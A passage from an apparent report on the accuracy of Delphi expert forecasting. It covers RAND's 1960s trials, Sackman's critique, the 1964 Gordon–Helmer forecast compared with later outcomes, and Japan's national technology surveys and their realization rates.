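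Some of the improvement on almanac questions may have had little to do with knowledge. In one set of 148 questions, first-round medians that were too low improved in 78 cases and got worse in 32, while those that were too high improved in 10 and got worse in 28. The simplest reading is that second-round medians tended to rise regardless of the truth, which usually helped because most first-round medians were too low. For the predictions in the 1969 trial, medians improved in about three-quarters of cases whether they started too low or too high, so that trial is better evidence that feedback can move a group towards the truth. Dalkey and Brown could not explain why the results for almanac questions and predictions differed.

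People may also improve simply because they think again. In RAND's small 1964 experiment, Dalkey reported that the 11 people who answered again without feedback converged, and that their second answers were as accurate as those of the 23 people who received feedback. The 1968 trials favored feedback instead. In two groups that answered again without it, the medians improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16, while in a comparison group that received feedback, they improved on eight and got worse on five. These numbers are too small to settle the question. Rowe and Wright cite two later studies, from 1982 and 1984, in which groups that received feedback did no better, or did worse, than groups that merely answered again.

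Sending back reasons did not help in the 1968 trials either, unlike in Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment. The reasons came only from students whose answers lay outside the quartiles, and Dalkey suspected that adding more opinions brings rapidly diminishing returns. New facts may help more. In a 1969 series of almanac trials, groups that received an extra fact before the second round reduced their average error from 1.28 to 0.81, or from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 2.2. The comparison groups' average error fell only from 1.20 to 1.14. The best use of a second round may be to pass on information that some of the panel lacked.

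### Delphi against averages, meetings and markets

Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with averaging the first-round estimates. Twelve favoured Delphi, two favoured averaging, and two found no substantial difference. The 12 are weaker evidence than that count suggests. Five reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, but two of those may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been chance. The remaining two found gains only under certain conditions. In one, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate on questions in their own fields and less accurate on questions outside them. In the other, panels improved at predicting *when* an event would happen but not *if* it would.

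In the two studies that went against Delphi, feedback made groups worse on seven of eight questions and three of four. A tally like this also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. Rowe and Wright themselves say that the differences are not always big and may not justify the extra time and expense. According to *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied an earlier review of theirs, there are few validation studies, and these often leave out the conditions that would show why Delphi worked or failed.

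Delphi has a clearer advantage over ordinary meetings. Rowe and Wright count five studies that favor Delphi, one that favors meetings, two ties, and one in which Delphi did better on almanac questions but worse on forecasts. In one of RAND's own trials, two groups of five graduate students alternated between discussing questions and answering anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaire medians were more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion groups on seven. In a 1966 doctoral study by Robert Campbell, business students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi groups were more accurate than freely interacting groups on 13 and less accurate on two. When Campbell then had the Delphi groups discuss some of the indicators face to face, their forecasts got worse on seven of nine.

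These meetings may have been unusually bad. A 1979 study found that groups with leaders trained to guide a discussion did significantly better than Delphi, though its measure combined the quality of a decision with how readily members accepted it. Rowe and Wright also concede that members of real committees care about the outcome and know one another's strengths, unlike groups of students. They still recommend Delphi because the evidence favours it.

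A prediction market is another way to combine opinions. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is the group's estimate of its probability. Traders who are more certain can stake more, so the market gives them more weight, whereas a Delphi median counts everyone equally. Direct comparisons are rare. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task* (2011), Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong gave groups ten factual questions with percentages as answers and found no significant difference in overall accuracy among the methods. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and matched them on the rest, while markets were less accurate than meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. Delphi was also more accurate than a plain average, but markets improved little on that average.

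The experiment probably understates what markets can do with daily news, because factual questions that nobody can look up give traders little to trade on. Markets are also poorly suited to questions about the distant future. A trader who buys a contract on machine superintelligence by 2060 might have to wait decades to be paid, and would want compensation for tying up the money. The price would then reflect interest rates as well as beliefs. Delphi panellists only fill in a questionnaire, so their forecasts don't have this problem.

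### Sackman's critique and the replies

In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Harold Sackman of RAND examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that governments and companies should stop using the conventional method until someone had validated it scientifically. He judged the method against the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and found that the studies rarely reported sampling errors, described how they had chosen their experts, or repeated a poll with a new panel.

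One objection, made by Sackman, is that the consensus is manufactured. Once panellists know the median, he argued, they have in effect been told the "correct" answer, and because another round is dull, they have a reason to give in. He compared this to a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People in a dark room watched a fixed point of light that seemed to drift, and estimated how far it had moved. When they heard one another's estimates, their answers converged within three or four sessions, though the light had not moved.

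Sackman also cited a study by Douglas McGregor from the same decade, in which 246 people guessed the next year's membership of the American Communist Party. Without any information, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. After McGregor gave them past figures that were five times too high, the middle half ran from 160,000 to 180,000. The true membership was about 35,000, so the false figures had brought the group much closer to agreement on an answer that was still badly wrong. A separate group that received the correct past figures gave answers mostly between 33,000 and 38,000. But McGregor presented the false figures as facts, whereas a Delphi panellist knows that the median is only other people's opinion. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of bad information than about the effect of feedback.

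Defenders of Delphi can reply that the method does not require consensus. Also, if Delphi worked as Sherif's experiment suggests, answers would converge without tending towards the truth, but the student trials found a weak tendency towards it. Still, the overconvergence that Dalkey and Brown measured supports Sackman's distrust of agreement reached after feedback.

Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, asked whether the process improves forecasts or simply induces consensus. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed social psychology and concluded that anonymity does not remove all pressure towards consensus. Panellists may also treat other people's confidence as a sign of status, although it is a poor guide to expertise. In the 2023 experiment on group size, Bolger and colleagues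 counted changes of opinion separately from "virtuous" changes, meaning those towards the truth, because panellists can change their opinions often but rarely move towards the truth.

Sackman's second charge is that nobody had shown that experts forecast better than other people. In a Canadian study of future communication services in the home, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave very similar answers. Sackman had also asked classes of graduate students to rank the items from RAND's 1964 technology forecast in the order they expected them to happen, and their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the experts'. Sackman offered this as a hypothesis to test, because the exercise had no proper controls and the students had several more years of news to draw on.

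If experts and others give similar answers, both groups could be right or both wrong, so the similarity does not show that experts are useless. Studies that checked forecasts against outcomes are better evidence. In one from 1950, the better-informed half of the forecasters got 56% of short-term predictions right and the other half got 50%, a difference that could have been chance. Rowe and Wright accept that expertise is of limited value in forecasting change, but they think the second round works better with people who know the subject. The computing and naval panels support that. If informed outsiders forecast as well as specialists, a facilitator has more people to choose from, but that would not show whether a second round helps the outsiders.

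The third criticism is that the questions are too vague for the answers to be right or wrong. Sackman's example was a question about the year in which mass information utilities will become commonplace. A panellist thinking of printed books could answer with the sixteenth century, one thinking of radio with the 1920s, and one thinking of interactive home computers with the 1980s. Sackman called such questions inkblots, after the psychological test in which people describe what they see in a random shape. The answers were also often hasty. While serving on a Canadian panel, Sackman answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and told the organisers that such judgements deserved no confidence.

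Careful wording largely answers this objection, though even a question that looks precise can go wrong. Dalkey and Brown asked how many new homes builders in the United States would start in July 1969, and recorded the true answer as 1,356,000. That is about a year's worth of American housebuilding at the time, so the figure was almost certainly an annual rate, and the groups' error by a factor of nearly 50 is little evidence of poor judgement. Sackman doubted that better wording would be enough for complex events. One sentence cannot spell out all the assumptions behind a forecast, and Sackman thought a single event might need a whole questionnaire.

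Sackman also disputed the experiments that favoured Delphi. Campbell's comparison groups had no leaders and had to hold meetings of a fixed length, and Campbell never checked whether extending the recent trend would have done as well as either method. Rowe and Wright argue that most experiments are biased against Delphi because they test an unrepresentative version of it, in which students answer trivia questions and see only medians, instead of experts answering meaningful questions and seeing each other's reasons. Both complaints are fair, and together they make it hard to say how a well-run Delphi would compare with a well-run meeting.

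Sackman recommended giving the work to social scientists trained in rigorous questionnaires, who could write clearer questions and choose more representative samples, and would report margins of error. But a forecast of an event thirty years away can't be checked until then, so their questionnaires would have no more evidence of accuracy than the Delphi method on the hardest forecasts.

### From almanac questions to distant events

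The student trials suited Delphi in one important way, because the group already held pieces of the answer. One of Dalkey's questions asked how many votes John F. Kennedy received in Texas in 1960. One student might have a good idea of the state's population, and another might know that it usually voted Democratic. Feedback can spread such information through the group. Rowe and Wright discuss a 1990 experiment in which all the panellists had the same information. Delphi did no better than a plain average, and they say it had no basis for doing better.

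Experts on a technology decades away are closer to the panel in the 1990 experiment. They know different things about present systems, and exchanging those facts may correct some mistakes. But none of them has information the others lack about how fast machines could improve themselves, and they may all share the same wrong assumption about it. In the formula's terms, a second round can reduce the errors that differ between panellists, but most of the error in a long-range forecast may be shared.

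Dalkey's account of who changes their estimate may also fail here. A student who doesn't know how many telephones there were in Africa probably realises this and is happy to move toward the median. An expert who has publicly defended a date for superintelligence for ten years may refuse to move because they are committed to it, while a more open-minded colleague may move away from a better estimate. Nobody has tested whether the experts who refuse to move are more accurate on questions like this, because that would require knowing the correct answers.

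Students forecasting next month's news can also find out fairly quickly how they did. In one of the 1968 experiments, Dalkey gave a group the true answer after each question, and individuals' first answers improved somewhat over 20 questions, although the group medians did not. People who forecast events decades away get almost no such feedback. Agreement between panels doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate, because two panels drawn from the same profession could make the same mistakes. In a 1969 study that Sackman discusses, two groups of experts gave dates for the same 55 events, and the differences between their medians had a standard deviation of about three and a half years, which is reasonably consistent for long-range forecasts.

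Some of these differences could favour Delphi. Experts who exchange detailed reasons over several weeks might improve more than students who see a median and answer again the same afternoon. Panels improved at forecasting when events would happen but not whether they would, which would favour questions about dates, at least for events that are sure to happen.

In Japan's survey, most of the medians that changed between rounds moved to later dates. If panels tend to do this whatever the question, the second round will improve forecasts that start out too early and make worse those that start out too late. Researchers need old forecasts whose dates have passed to find out which is more common.

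## The 1964 RAND forecast and what happened

Most of the dates in the first published Delphi forecast have now passed. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes what 82 people expected from the next 50 years and, more tentatively, from the years up to 2100. Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Olaf Helmer ran the poll over twelve months in 1963 and 1964.

### Six panels and four questionnaires

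Gordon and Helmer set up panels on six subjects: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 were RAND staff and seven were RAND consultants, so just over half had ties to the organisation running the poll. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Engineers and physical scientists made up 37 of the 82, and social scientists nine.

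Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. The first was open-ended. The science panel, for example, had to list breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, and the organisers reduced its answers to 49 items. This question tilted the list towards breakthroughs likely to happen, since panellists who followed it would leave out anything they thought infeasible. On the second questionnaire, panellists divided the probability of each item among several periods, and the organisers worked out the year by which each panellist's answers implied a 50% chance. In the third and fourth, the organisers showed the panel where it agreed and asked people with outlying dates for their reasons.

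The panels' membership also changed between rounds. The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth, and 42% of its members answered only once. Only the weapons panel had more than about a fifth of its members answer all four rounds. Some of the convergence was therefore measured across different groups of people.

### A machine with an IQ above 150

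The automation panel was first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The upper quartile of the answers was "never", so at least a quarter of the panel did not expect it to happen. Gordon and Helmer suspected that ambiguous wording caused some of the disagreement on questions like this, so in the third questionnaire they instead asked when a machine would be available that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025.

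The fourth questionnaire clarified that "comprehends" meant only responding to the printed questions. It also included a minority view that a machine could do this within 20 years, because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000, narrowing the interquartile range from 40 years to 16.

The rewritten question could be checked later, but it also described an easier achievement, since a machine could outscore almost everyone on an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth. "Never" disappeared from the quartiles at least partly because the panel was now answering a different question.

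An IQ score is a ranking. Test makers set the average at 100 and, on most modern tests, the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 2,300 scores above 150. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so a person's score is also evidence of abilities that the test leaves out. This need not hold for a machine. In 2003 the computer scientists Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that scored close to the human average on a range of IQ tests, though it had no wider abilities.

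When a machine first passed an IQ of 150 depends on which test counts. In 2023 the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult test and put its verbal IQ at 155, although it failed some simple riddles. Machines took longer to do well on puzzles with diagrams. In 2025 the journalist Maxim Lott reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 136 on a visual test available online, but only 116 on a similar test that had never been online. The published puzzles, or discussions of them, were probably in the model's training data.

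The event the panel forecast therefore happened in 2023 at the earliest, 33 years after the final median. The range from the third questionnaire included 2023, but the final round moved the median five years further from the outcome and produced a range that ended in 2000.

### How disagreement grew with distance

When Gordon and Helmer asked a question more than once, the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the original. The ratio was 0.60 for the science panel, 0.61 for weapons, 0.63 for space and 0.73 for automation.

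They also found that the quartile range was, on average, about as wide as the event was distant, and that the median lay about a third of the way along it. Suppose that the median date is *x* years away. The range is then *x* years wide and begins *x*/3 years before the median, so the quartiles are at about

*x* − *x*/3 = 2*x*/3 years and *x* + 2*x*/3 = 5*x*/3 years from now.

For an event expected in 2000, 36 years away in 1964, the rule gives quartiles of 1988 and 2024. It fits some individual items well. The science panel's median date for controlled fusion power was 1986, 22 years away, so the rule gives quartiles of 1979 and 2001, and the panel's actual quartiles were 1980 and 2000.

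A simple explanation is that experts' estimates differ by a ratio. If one panellist consistently expects events to take twice as long as a second panellist does, their forecasts will be two years apart for an event the second expects in two years, and 20 years apart for one the second expects in 20 years. But the rule only predicts how much a panel will disagree, so all the panellists could still make the same error.

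The science, automation and space panels also gave the year by which they were 90% confident each event would happen. This was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. If fusion followed the same pattern, its 90% year would have been about 2004.

### Fifteen forecasts and their outcomes

Gordon and Helmer plotted most of their dates as bars on charts and printed numbers for only some, but they listed the items in order of median date. A span in the table such as "1974–79" therefore gives the medians of the nearest items with printed medians on either side. "By 1984" and "by 2000" come from their descriptions of the world in those years.

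Each of the 15 items comes from the science, automation, space or population panel, has a forecast date that has passed, and is definite enough to judge. These criteria exclude, for example, the widespread use of automatic decision-making by managers. The items include well-known successes and failures and are not a random sample, so the share that came true is not an estimate of the whole study's success rate.

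| Forecast | Panel | Median date or figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication system | Space | 1968 | Complete in 1969 |
| Crewed moon landing and return | Space | 1968–70 | July 1969 |
| Oral contraceptives or other cheap, simple birth control | Science | 1970 | The US approved the pill in 1960 |
| Automatic translators | Science | 1971–75 | The US Air Force used a rough one from 1970 |
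| Automatic translators with correct grammar | Automation | 1974–79 | Around 2016, with neural networks |
| Direct links from shops to banks to check credit | Automation | 1974–79 | A US card network computerised its checks in 1973 |
| X-ray lasers | Science | 1983–86 | A US laboratory demonstrated one in 1984 |
| Permanent moon base for 10 people | Space | By 1984 | Has not happened |
| Controlled fusion power | Science | 1986 | Has not happened |
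| Limited control of regional weather | Science | 1990 | Has not happened |
| Machine with an IQ above 150 | Automation | 1990 | 2023 at the earliest |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | Science | 1994 | Has not happened |
| Control of some hereditary defects by changing genes | Science | 2000 | French doctors reported a successful treatment in 2000 |
| Crewed landing on Mars and return | Space | By 2000 | Has not happened |
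| World population in 2000 | Population | 5.1 billion | About 6.1 billion |

Seven of the developments arrived roughly on time or early, two arrived decades late, and five have not arrived. Some of the successes needed little foresight. The pill was already on sale in the United States when the panel gave its date, though the item may have meant something cheaper and more widely available. The moon landing and the satellite network were part of programmes already under way. The space panel's ranges were very narrow for events in the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable its members expected to keep.

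The gene forecast is more impressive, because the date was 36 years away and no such treatment existed yet. But the panel predicted only that changing genes to control some hereditary defects would be feasible by then. As a forecast of when doctors would routinely offer the treatment, the date would have been much too early.

For seven of these items the study gives the quartiles as well as the median. Two outcomes, satellites and genes, fell inside the range. Contraception came earlier than its range, and the other four came later than theirs, all of which had upper quartiles of 2000. If the quartile ranges measured the chance of being right, about half of the outcomes should fall inside them. Seven hand-picked items aren't enough to test this, but the four large errors were all optimistic. One panellist seems to have noticed the mood at the time, and complained of a feeling that "hardly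 anything is beyond us".

The two translation items show how much the wording matters. The US Air Force's system from 1970 was good enough for analysts who wanted the gist of a Russian paper, which arguably meets the science panel's wording. The automation panel's item required correct grammar, and the panel's forecast date was about 40 years too early.

The space forecasts failed as much because of budgets as because of engineering. The United States spent far less on crewed exploration after the moon landings, and the last crew left the moon in December 1972. Gordon and Helmer asked only the weapons panel for two dates, one assuming that existing policies continued and another assuming a crash programme. For more than half the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to cut the wait by at least half. When the panellists then had to give a single date that allowed for the chance of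 such a programme, the precision of their forecasts fell by about 30%. Asking the space panel for both dates would have shown how much the panel thought the moon base depended on money.

The population forecast failed for a different reason. The panel expected growth to slow, mainly because people would accept birth control, although its members disagreed about this factor more than any other. World population passed the panel's figure for 2000, 5.1 billion, in about 1988. Constant growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate in the early 1960s, would have given about 6.4 billion in 2000, which is closer to the actual population. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel's forecast was well below a simple extrapolation, and wondered whether it would have stayed so low if members had examined one another's reasons for another round or two. Each questionnaire also drew only seven to 13 answers.

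In a later guide to the Delphi method, Gordon made a quick list of 13 forecasts from the study that were on target and five big misses: fusion, general immunisation, weather control, population and the Mars landing. The list is generous, since it counts translation as a plain success by ignoring dates and leaves out the moon base. It also changes the panel's "reliable weather forecasts" to "more reliable" ones, a forecast that almost any progress would satisfy.

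The panel expected the world's population to reach about 8 billion by 2100. It was already 7.8 billion in 2020, so the forecast was about 80 years too late, according to a short RAND article, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020).

### Forecasts that change the outcome

One panellist objected that a published forecast might change the event it describes. For example, a forecast that the economy will do well could encourage businesses to invest and so come true, while a forecast that the Soviet Union would reach the moon first could make the United States work harder and so prove false. The panellist added that even stating a probability would involve circular reasoning, because the probability would depend on the statement.

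Gordon and Helmer answered the charge of circularity with a small piece of mathematics. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of the event if somebody announces that its probability is *x*. If the announcement has no effect, *f*(*x*) is the same for every *x*. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, *f*(*x*) rises with *x*, and if it is self-defeating, *f*(*x*) falls. In each case they held that there is at least one value for which

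*f*(*x*) = *x*.

A forecaster who announces that value will be right, even after the announcement has had its effect.

If the chance of losing the race to the moon is 80% when the forecast is zero, and falls steadily to 20% as the forecast rises to 100%, then the actual chance is *f*(*x*) = 0.8 − 0.6*x*, where *x* is the forecast. This equals *x* when *x* is 0.5, so announcing a 50% chance makes the chance 50%. They added that in 1954 the economist Herbert Simon had published a similar but more detailed argument about election predictions.

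The argument depends on *f* changing smoothly, at least when forecasts are self-defeating. Suppose a government acts only when the announced chance of a disaster is above 50%, and the real chance is 70% if it does nothing and 20% if it acts. Announcing 50% or less makes the chance 70%, and announcing anything higher makes it 20%, so no announcement is correct. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, several announcements may be correct. If customers would stay calm after hearing that a bank had a 5% chance of failing, but would rush to withdraw their money after hearing 90%, both forecasts could be correct. The forecaster's choice between them would then affect whether the bank fails.

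Gordon and Helmer admitted that mathematics does not remove the temptation for panellists to "play politics" by giving the answer that will have the best effect instead of the one they believe. They denied that publishing the answers to their own questions could alter the course of history, but Helmer soon took more interest in that possibility. In a 1967 paper, *Prospects of Technological Progress*, he said that his main subject was the role of technological forecasting in shaping society's future, and that his forecasts for 2000 were only illustrations.

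### What the authors would have changed

Gordon and Helmer published a list of their study's defects. They wrote that perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, and that some asked for a single date for something that would develop gradually. Ten years later, Sackman made the same complaint about Delphi studies in general. Gordon and Helmer accepted some vagueness so that busy people would read the questions, but thought they could have been more specific.

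Gordon and Helmer blamed the two-month gaps for some of the dropouts, and thought they could have cut the gaps to one month with better planning and perhaps no overseas members. The gaps also left time for world events to affect the answers. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the war panel estimated the chance of another major war, and its estimates fell. No one who answered both times raised their estimate for the next ten years. Gordon and Helmer thought events in those seven months had probably made the panel more hopeful. If so, the estimates fell more because of those events than because of feedback.

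Few panellists were equally competent on every question, and answers from volunteers on other panels diluted the experts' answers further. The authors considered asking people to leave a question blank when unsure. They preferred to have everyone answer every question and rate their own competence on it, although they did not know how to compare different people's ratings.

Gordon and Helmer's most serious admission was that they had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind unusual estimates or given the rest of the panel enough chance to criticise them. They also later thought they should have kept and explored some items they had dropped early. For instance, the second automation questionnaire included a suggestion for personal, pocket-sized, high-speed computers, but this was not among the 25 developments in the panel's final forecast.

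## National technology surveys checked against later outcomes

RAND's 1964 poll was a single study with few checkable forecasts. Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, and later experts have judged whether thousands of the old forecasts came true. No other country has an unbroken series of this kind, according to Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011).

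### What Japan asks its experts

Japan imported the method from the United States while its economy was still catching up with the older industrial nations. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, explains that the government wanted a shared view of priorities that could guide industry, and that a questionnaire let experts disagree without confronting one another. Some results led directly to policy. In 1972, for example, ministries used them to signal to companies that they should bet on the fax machine.

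The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government body, has run the surveys since the fifth in 1992. Committees of experts write several hundred short statements, called topics, each describing a development that might happen in the next 30 years. According to NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), 135 experts on 12 panels wrote 832 topics for the ninth survey, and about 2,900 people responded. They rated each topic's importance and, as in the tenth survey, gave separate dates for technical realisation and use in society. They could also answer that a development would never happen or that they didn't know.

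The other surveys, like the tenth, have had two rounds. The eleventh, in 2019, had 6,697 participants in the first round and 5,352 in the second, so about 80% returned, a much higher share than in the tenth. NISTEP's 2024 invitation to experts for the twelfth survey described 836 topics in eight fields, looking ahead to 2055.

### Where the 70% comes from

Yokoo reports that around 70% of the topics in the first five surveys have come true. The 12 panels of the ninth survey judged each old topic fully realised, partially realised or not realised. "Partially realised" covered topics with several parts, only some of which had happened, and topics that had happened from some points of view but not others.

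Earlier verdicts show how much the total depends on the middle category. In its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, the Institute for Future Engineering, which has long worked on the surveys with NISTEP, compiled the verdicts reached about 20 years after each survey. The table combines these verdicts with Yokoo's figures for the size of each survey. The last column shows the share of topics the institute classed as short-term, meaning experts had expected them within about ten years.

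| Survey | Topics | Responses | Judged in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Short-term topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 644 | 2,482 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 24% |
| 2nd (1977) | 656 | 1,316 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 32% |
| 3rd (1982) | 800 | 1,727 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 27% |
| 4th (1987) | 1,071 | 2,007 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% | 13% |
| 5th (1992) | 1,149 | 2,385 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 2% |

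Weighted by the number of topics, these figures come to about 18% fully realised and 53% partly realised, or 71% in total. Reading "70% came true" as "70% were fully realised" therefore overstates the share of complete successes by a factor of about four.

The share of complete successes fell with every survey, but this does not show that Japan's experts were getting worse. The later surveys had far fewer short-term topics, which had the most time to come true before anyone judged them. The institute also points out that, from the third survey on, more topics concerned when a technology would be widely used. Judges often rated these partial successes because use depends on social conditions and is hard to assess. Yokoo also found that the share of complete successes rises as the years pass, while the share of failures stays near 30%. Partial successes tend to become complete, but most topics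 that look like failures after 20 years turn out to be impossible or obsolete.

The judges were sometimes generous in rating topics as partially realised. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the fifth survey that the judges in 2009 thought had arrived more than five years early, and all 13 were rated as partially realised. One is artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought processes, which the experts had forecast for 2017. Another is an explanation of how thought relates to the activity of neurons, forecast for 2018. Neuroscientists had learned something about this by 2009, but few would have said they were nearly ten years ahead of schedule.

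Different judges also seem to have applied different standards. The second survey scored 84% in 1994, counting partial successes. Cuhls gives 68% for the same survey, probably from a later evaluation. Since few technologies disappear once they exist, most of the drop must come from stricter judges or a different count of topics.

### Whether the dates were right

A development counts as a success in the realization rate whether it came in the forecast year or decades away from it. The judges did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say what year something came about. In the sixth survey, for example, experts gave 2015 as the year in which scientists would be able to clone livestock from ordinary body cells. Researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, shortly after the experts answered, so a judge could mark this topic as fully realized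 even though the forecast was 18 years off.

The rate also depends on when the judges meet. Suppose a panel forecasts three developments for 1980, 1985 and 1990, and all three happen in 1989. The rate would be 0% if the judges met in 1988 and 100% if they met in 1990, although the forecasts are the same. The 100% would include two forecasts that were at least four years too early.

It is unclear whether Japan's experts were too optimistic. According to Yokoo, they usually forecast dates 15 to 20 years after the survey, so most of the dates had passed or were close when the forecasts were assessed at 20 years. If the dates were about right overall, roughly half of the developments, or somewhat more, should have happened by then. Between 10% and 28% had happened on the strict count, which would make the experts far too optimistic, but between 64% and 84% had happened on the lenient count, which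 would make them about right or even too cautious.

Topics that experts expected early came true more often than topics they expected late, but this varied by field. In the fifth survey, 46 life-science topics had forecast dates after 2010. By the end of 2009, the judges had marked 29 of them (63%) as at least partly realised, close to the 68% for the survey as a whole. Yokoo suspects that experts habitually assume that anything medical will take a long time. In energy and space, where many forecasts were just as distant, only one or two topics were realised early.

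Other forecast dates kept moving later. In 1977 the experts expected a way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. In 1982 they expected it by 1999 or 2003 (the topic appeared in two fields), in 1987 by 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. Each of these surveys put the breakthrough 15 to 21 years away. The ninth survey forecast that the technique would exist by 2023 and be in general use by 2032. Someone who read only one survey would have seen a precise-looking date and no sign that the forecasts kept moving later.

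### Why topics failed

The judges recorded a reason for each failure. Technical difficulty was the most common, and it explained more than 75% of the failures in medicine and health care. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction and space. The experts had expected Japan to have a practical way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste by 2009 and to perform organ transplants nearly as often as Europe and the United States by 2001. The judges attributed both failures to social problems.

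Information technology had a high share of fully realised topics, while transport and energy had low shares even with partial successes included. The experts were good at foreseeing services. The 1971 survey described a worldwide real-time system for booking transport and hotels, and the 1992 survey described a network through which ordinary people in different places could share a virtual space, though neither mentioned the internet by name.

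The forecasters were less good at predicting which equipment would provide the services. Forecasts in computing and communications were more likely than those in other fields to fail because of a rival technology. The 1992 survey, for example, forecast that by 2004 an international network of ISDN lines, a digital form of the telephone service, would connect Japan to almost every country, but the internet made such a network unnecessary. The judges also marked electronic newspapers as a failure for lack of demand, because the topic had specified delivery by satellite or broadcast signal, even though plenty of people were reading newspapers online by then. A forecaster who describes the need without naming the equipment will score better on this kind of test, and may well be more useful to a planner.

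Judges also found a lack of demand for programming computers by voice, a 1977 topic. Judges today might decide differently, since people now dictate instructions to AI coding tools.

Cuhls thinks that counting realized topics is the wrong measure. A government may read a forecast, decide that it does not want the technology and stop funding it, so the survey was useful even though the topic counts as a failure. The opposite happened with the fax machine, where the ministries that published the forecast also encouraged companies to make it come true. This is a good reason not to judge the surveys as policy tools by their realization rates. It also makes those rates harder to interpret as evidence of how well experts foresee technology, because some of the successes and failures were partly caused by the surveys themselves.

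### The surveys of the 1990s

The most recent check covers the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. The Institute for Future Engineering carried it out for NISTEP and described the procedure in its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022). NISTEP published its evaluation in Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (2023). The institute examined 1,596 topics, of which 1,449 came from the sixth and seventh surveys. The other 147 were fifth-survey topics that earlier judges had marked as unrealised.

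The procedure was more careful than before. Staff first searched for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then sent NISTEP's network of experts an online questionnaire about the topics they could not settle. Specialists in each field reviewed the verdicts. The assessment again found about 70% of topics fully or partly realised. Including the 147 topics, which had already failed once, probably lowered the overall rate, so the rate for the sixth and seventh surveys alone may have been a little higher.

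The rules still favoured vague topics. A topic could count as partly realised, which the organisers treated as a success, if its definition was unclear but it had happened to some degree. Looser wording therefore made it easier for judges to find something that fitted. Sackman compared such vague questions to inkblots. Relying on press releases may also have raised the rate, because companies announce new technologies more readily than they announce failures.

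### Artificial intelligence in the Japanese surveys

Experts can only give dates for developments that the committees ask about, and the committees' interest in AI has risen and fallen. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Science and Technology Forecasts on Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, searched the surveys for topics that mention AI by name.

| Survey | 4th (1987) | 5th (1992) | 6th (1997) | 7th (2001) | 8th (2005) | 9th (2010) | 10th (2015) | 11th (2019) | 12th (2025) |
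|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the two peaks with periods of general enthusiasm for AI that began around 1980 and 2010. A keyword search misses topics that describe an intelligent machine in other words, but none of the ninth survey's 832 topics about the next 30 years mentioned AI by name, two years before neural networks transformed image recognition. Realization rates do not measure such omissions. Yokoo warns more generally that the surveys may have missed important technologies entirely.

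The latest survey comes much closer to the questions in this field, with topics that include general-purpose AI that is better than human experts, personal AI that acts as a doctor, tutor or secretary, and AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment. Another is measures to deal with a singularity caused by AI that surpasses people. Respondents gave it an importance score of 78, and Kishimoto and Tomizawa treat scores of 80 and above as high. General-purpose AI scored 79. AI that drafts and compares designs for infrastructure scored 86, as did the use of AI to create jobs and halve working hours.

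The singularity topic is about preparations, which could be fully realised without any machine surpassing humans, so a date for it would be a forecast of policy. Respondents also ranked other topics as more important. Koiwai (2026) lists the top five, which concern recycling in battery manufacture, urban flooding, river embankment failure, intrusion into control systems and weather forecasting.

### Checks outside Japan

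Large technology Delphis are common, but evaluators have more often examined how organisers ran them than whether the forecasts came true. For instance, *A critical evaluation of 42, large‐scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) assessed the surveys' quality against six steps for a defensible Delphi. The surveys averaged about 2,000 participants and asked up to about 450 questions.

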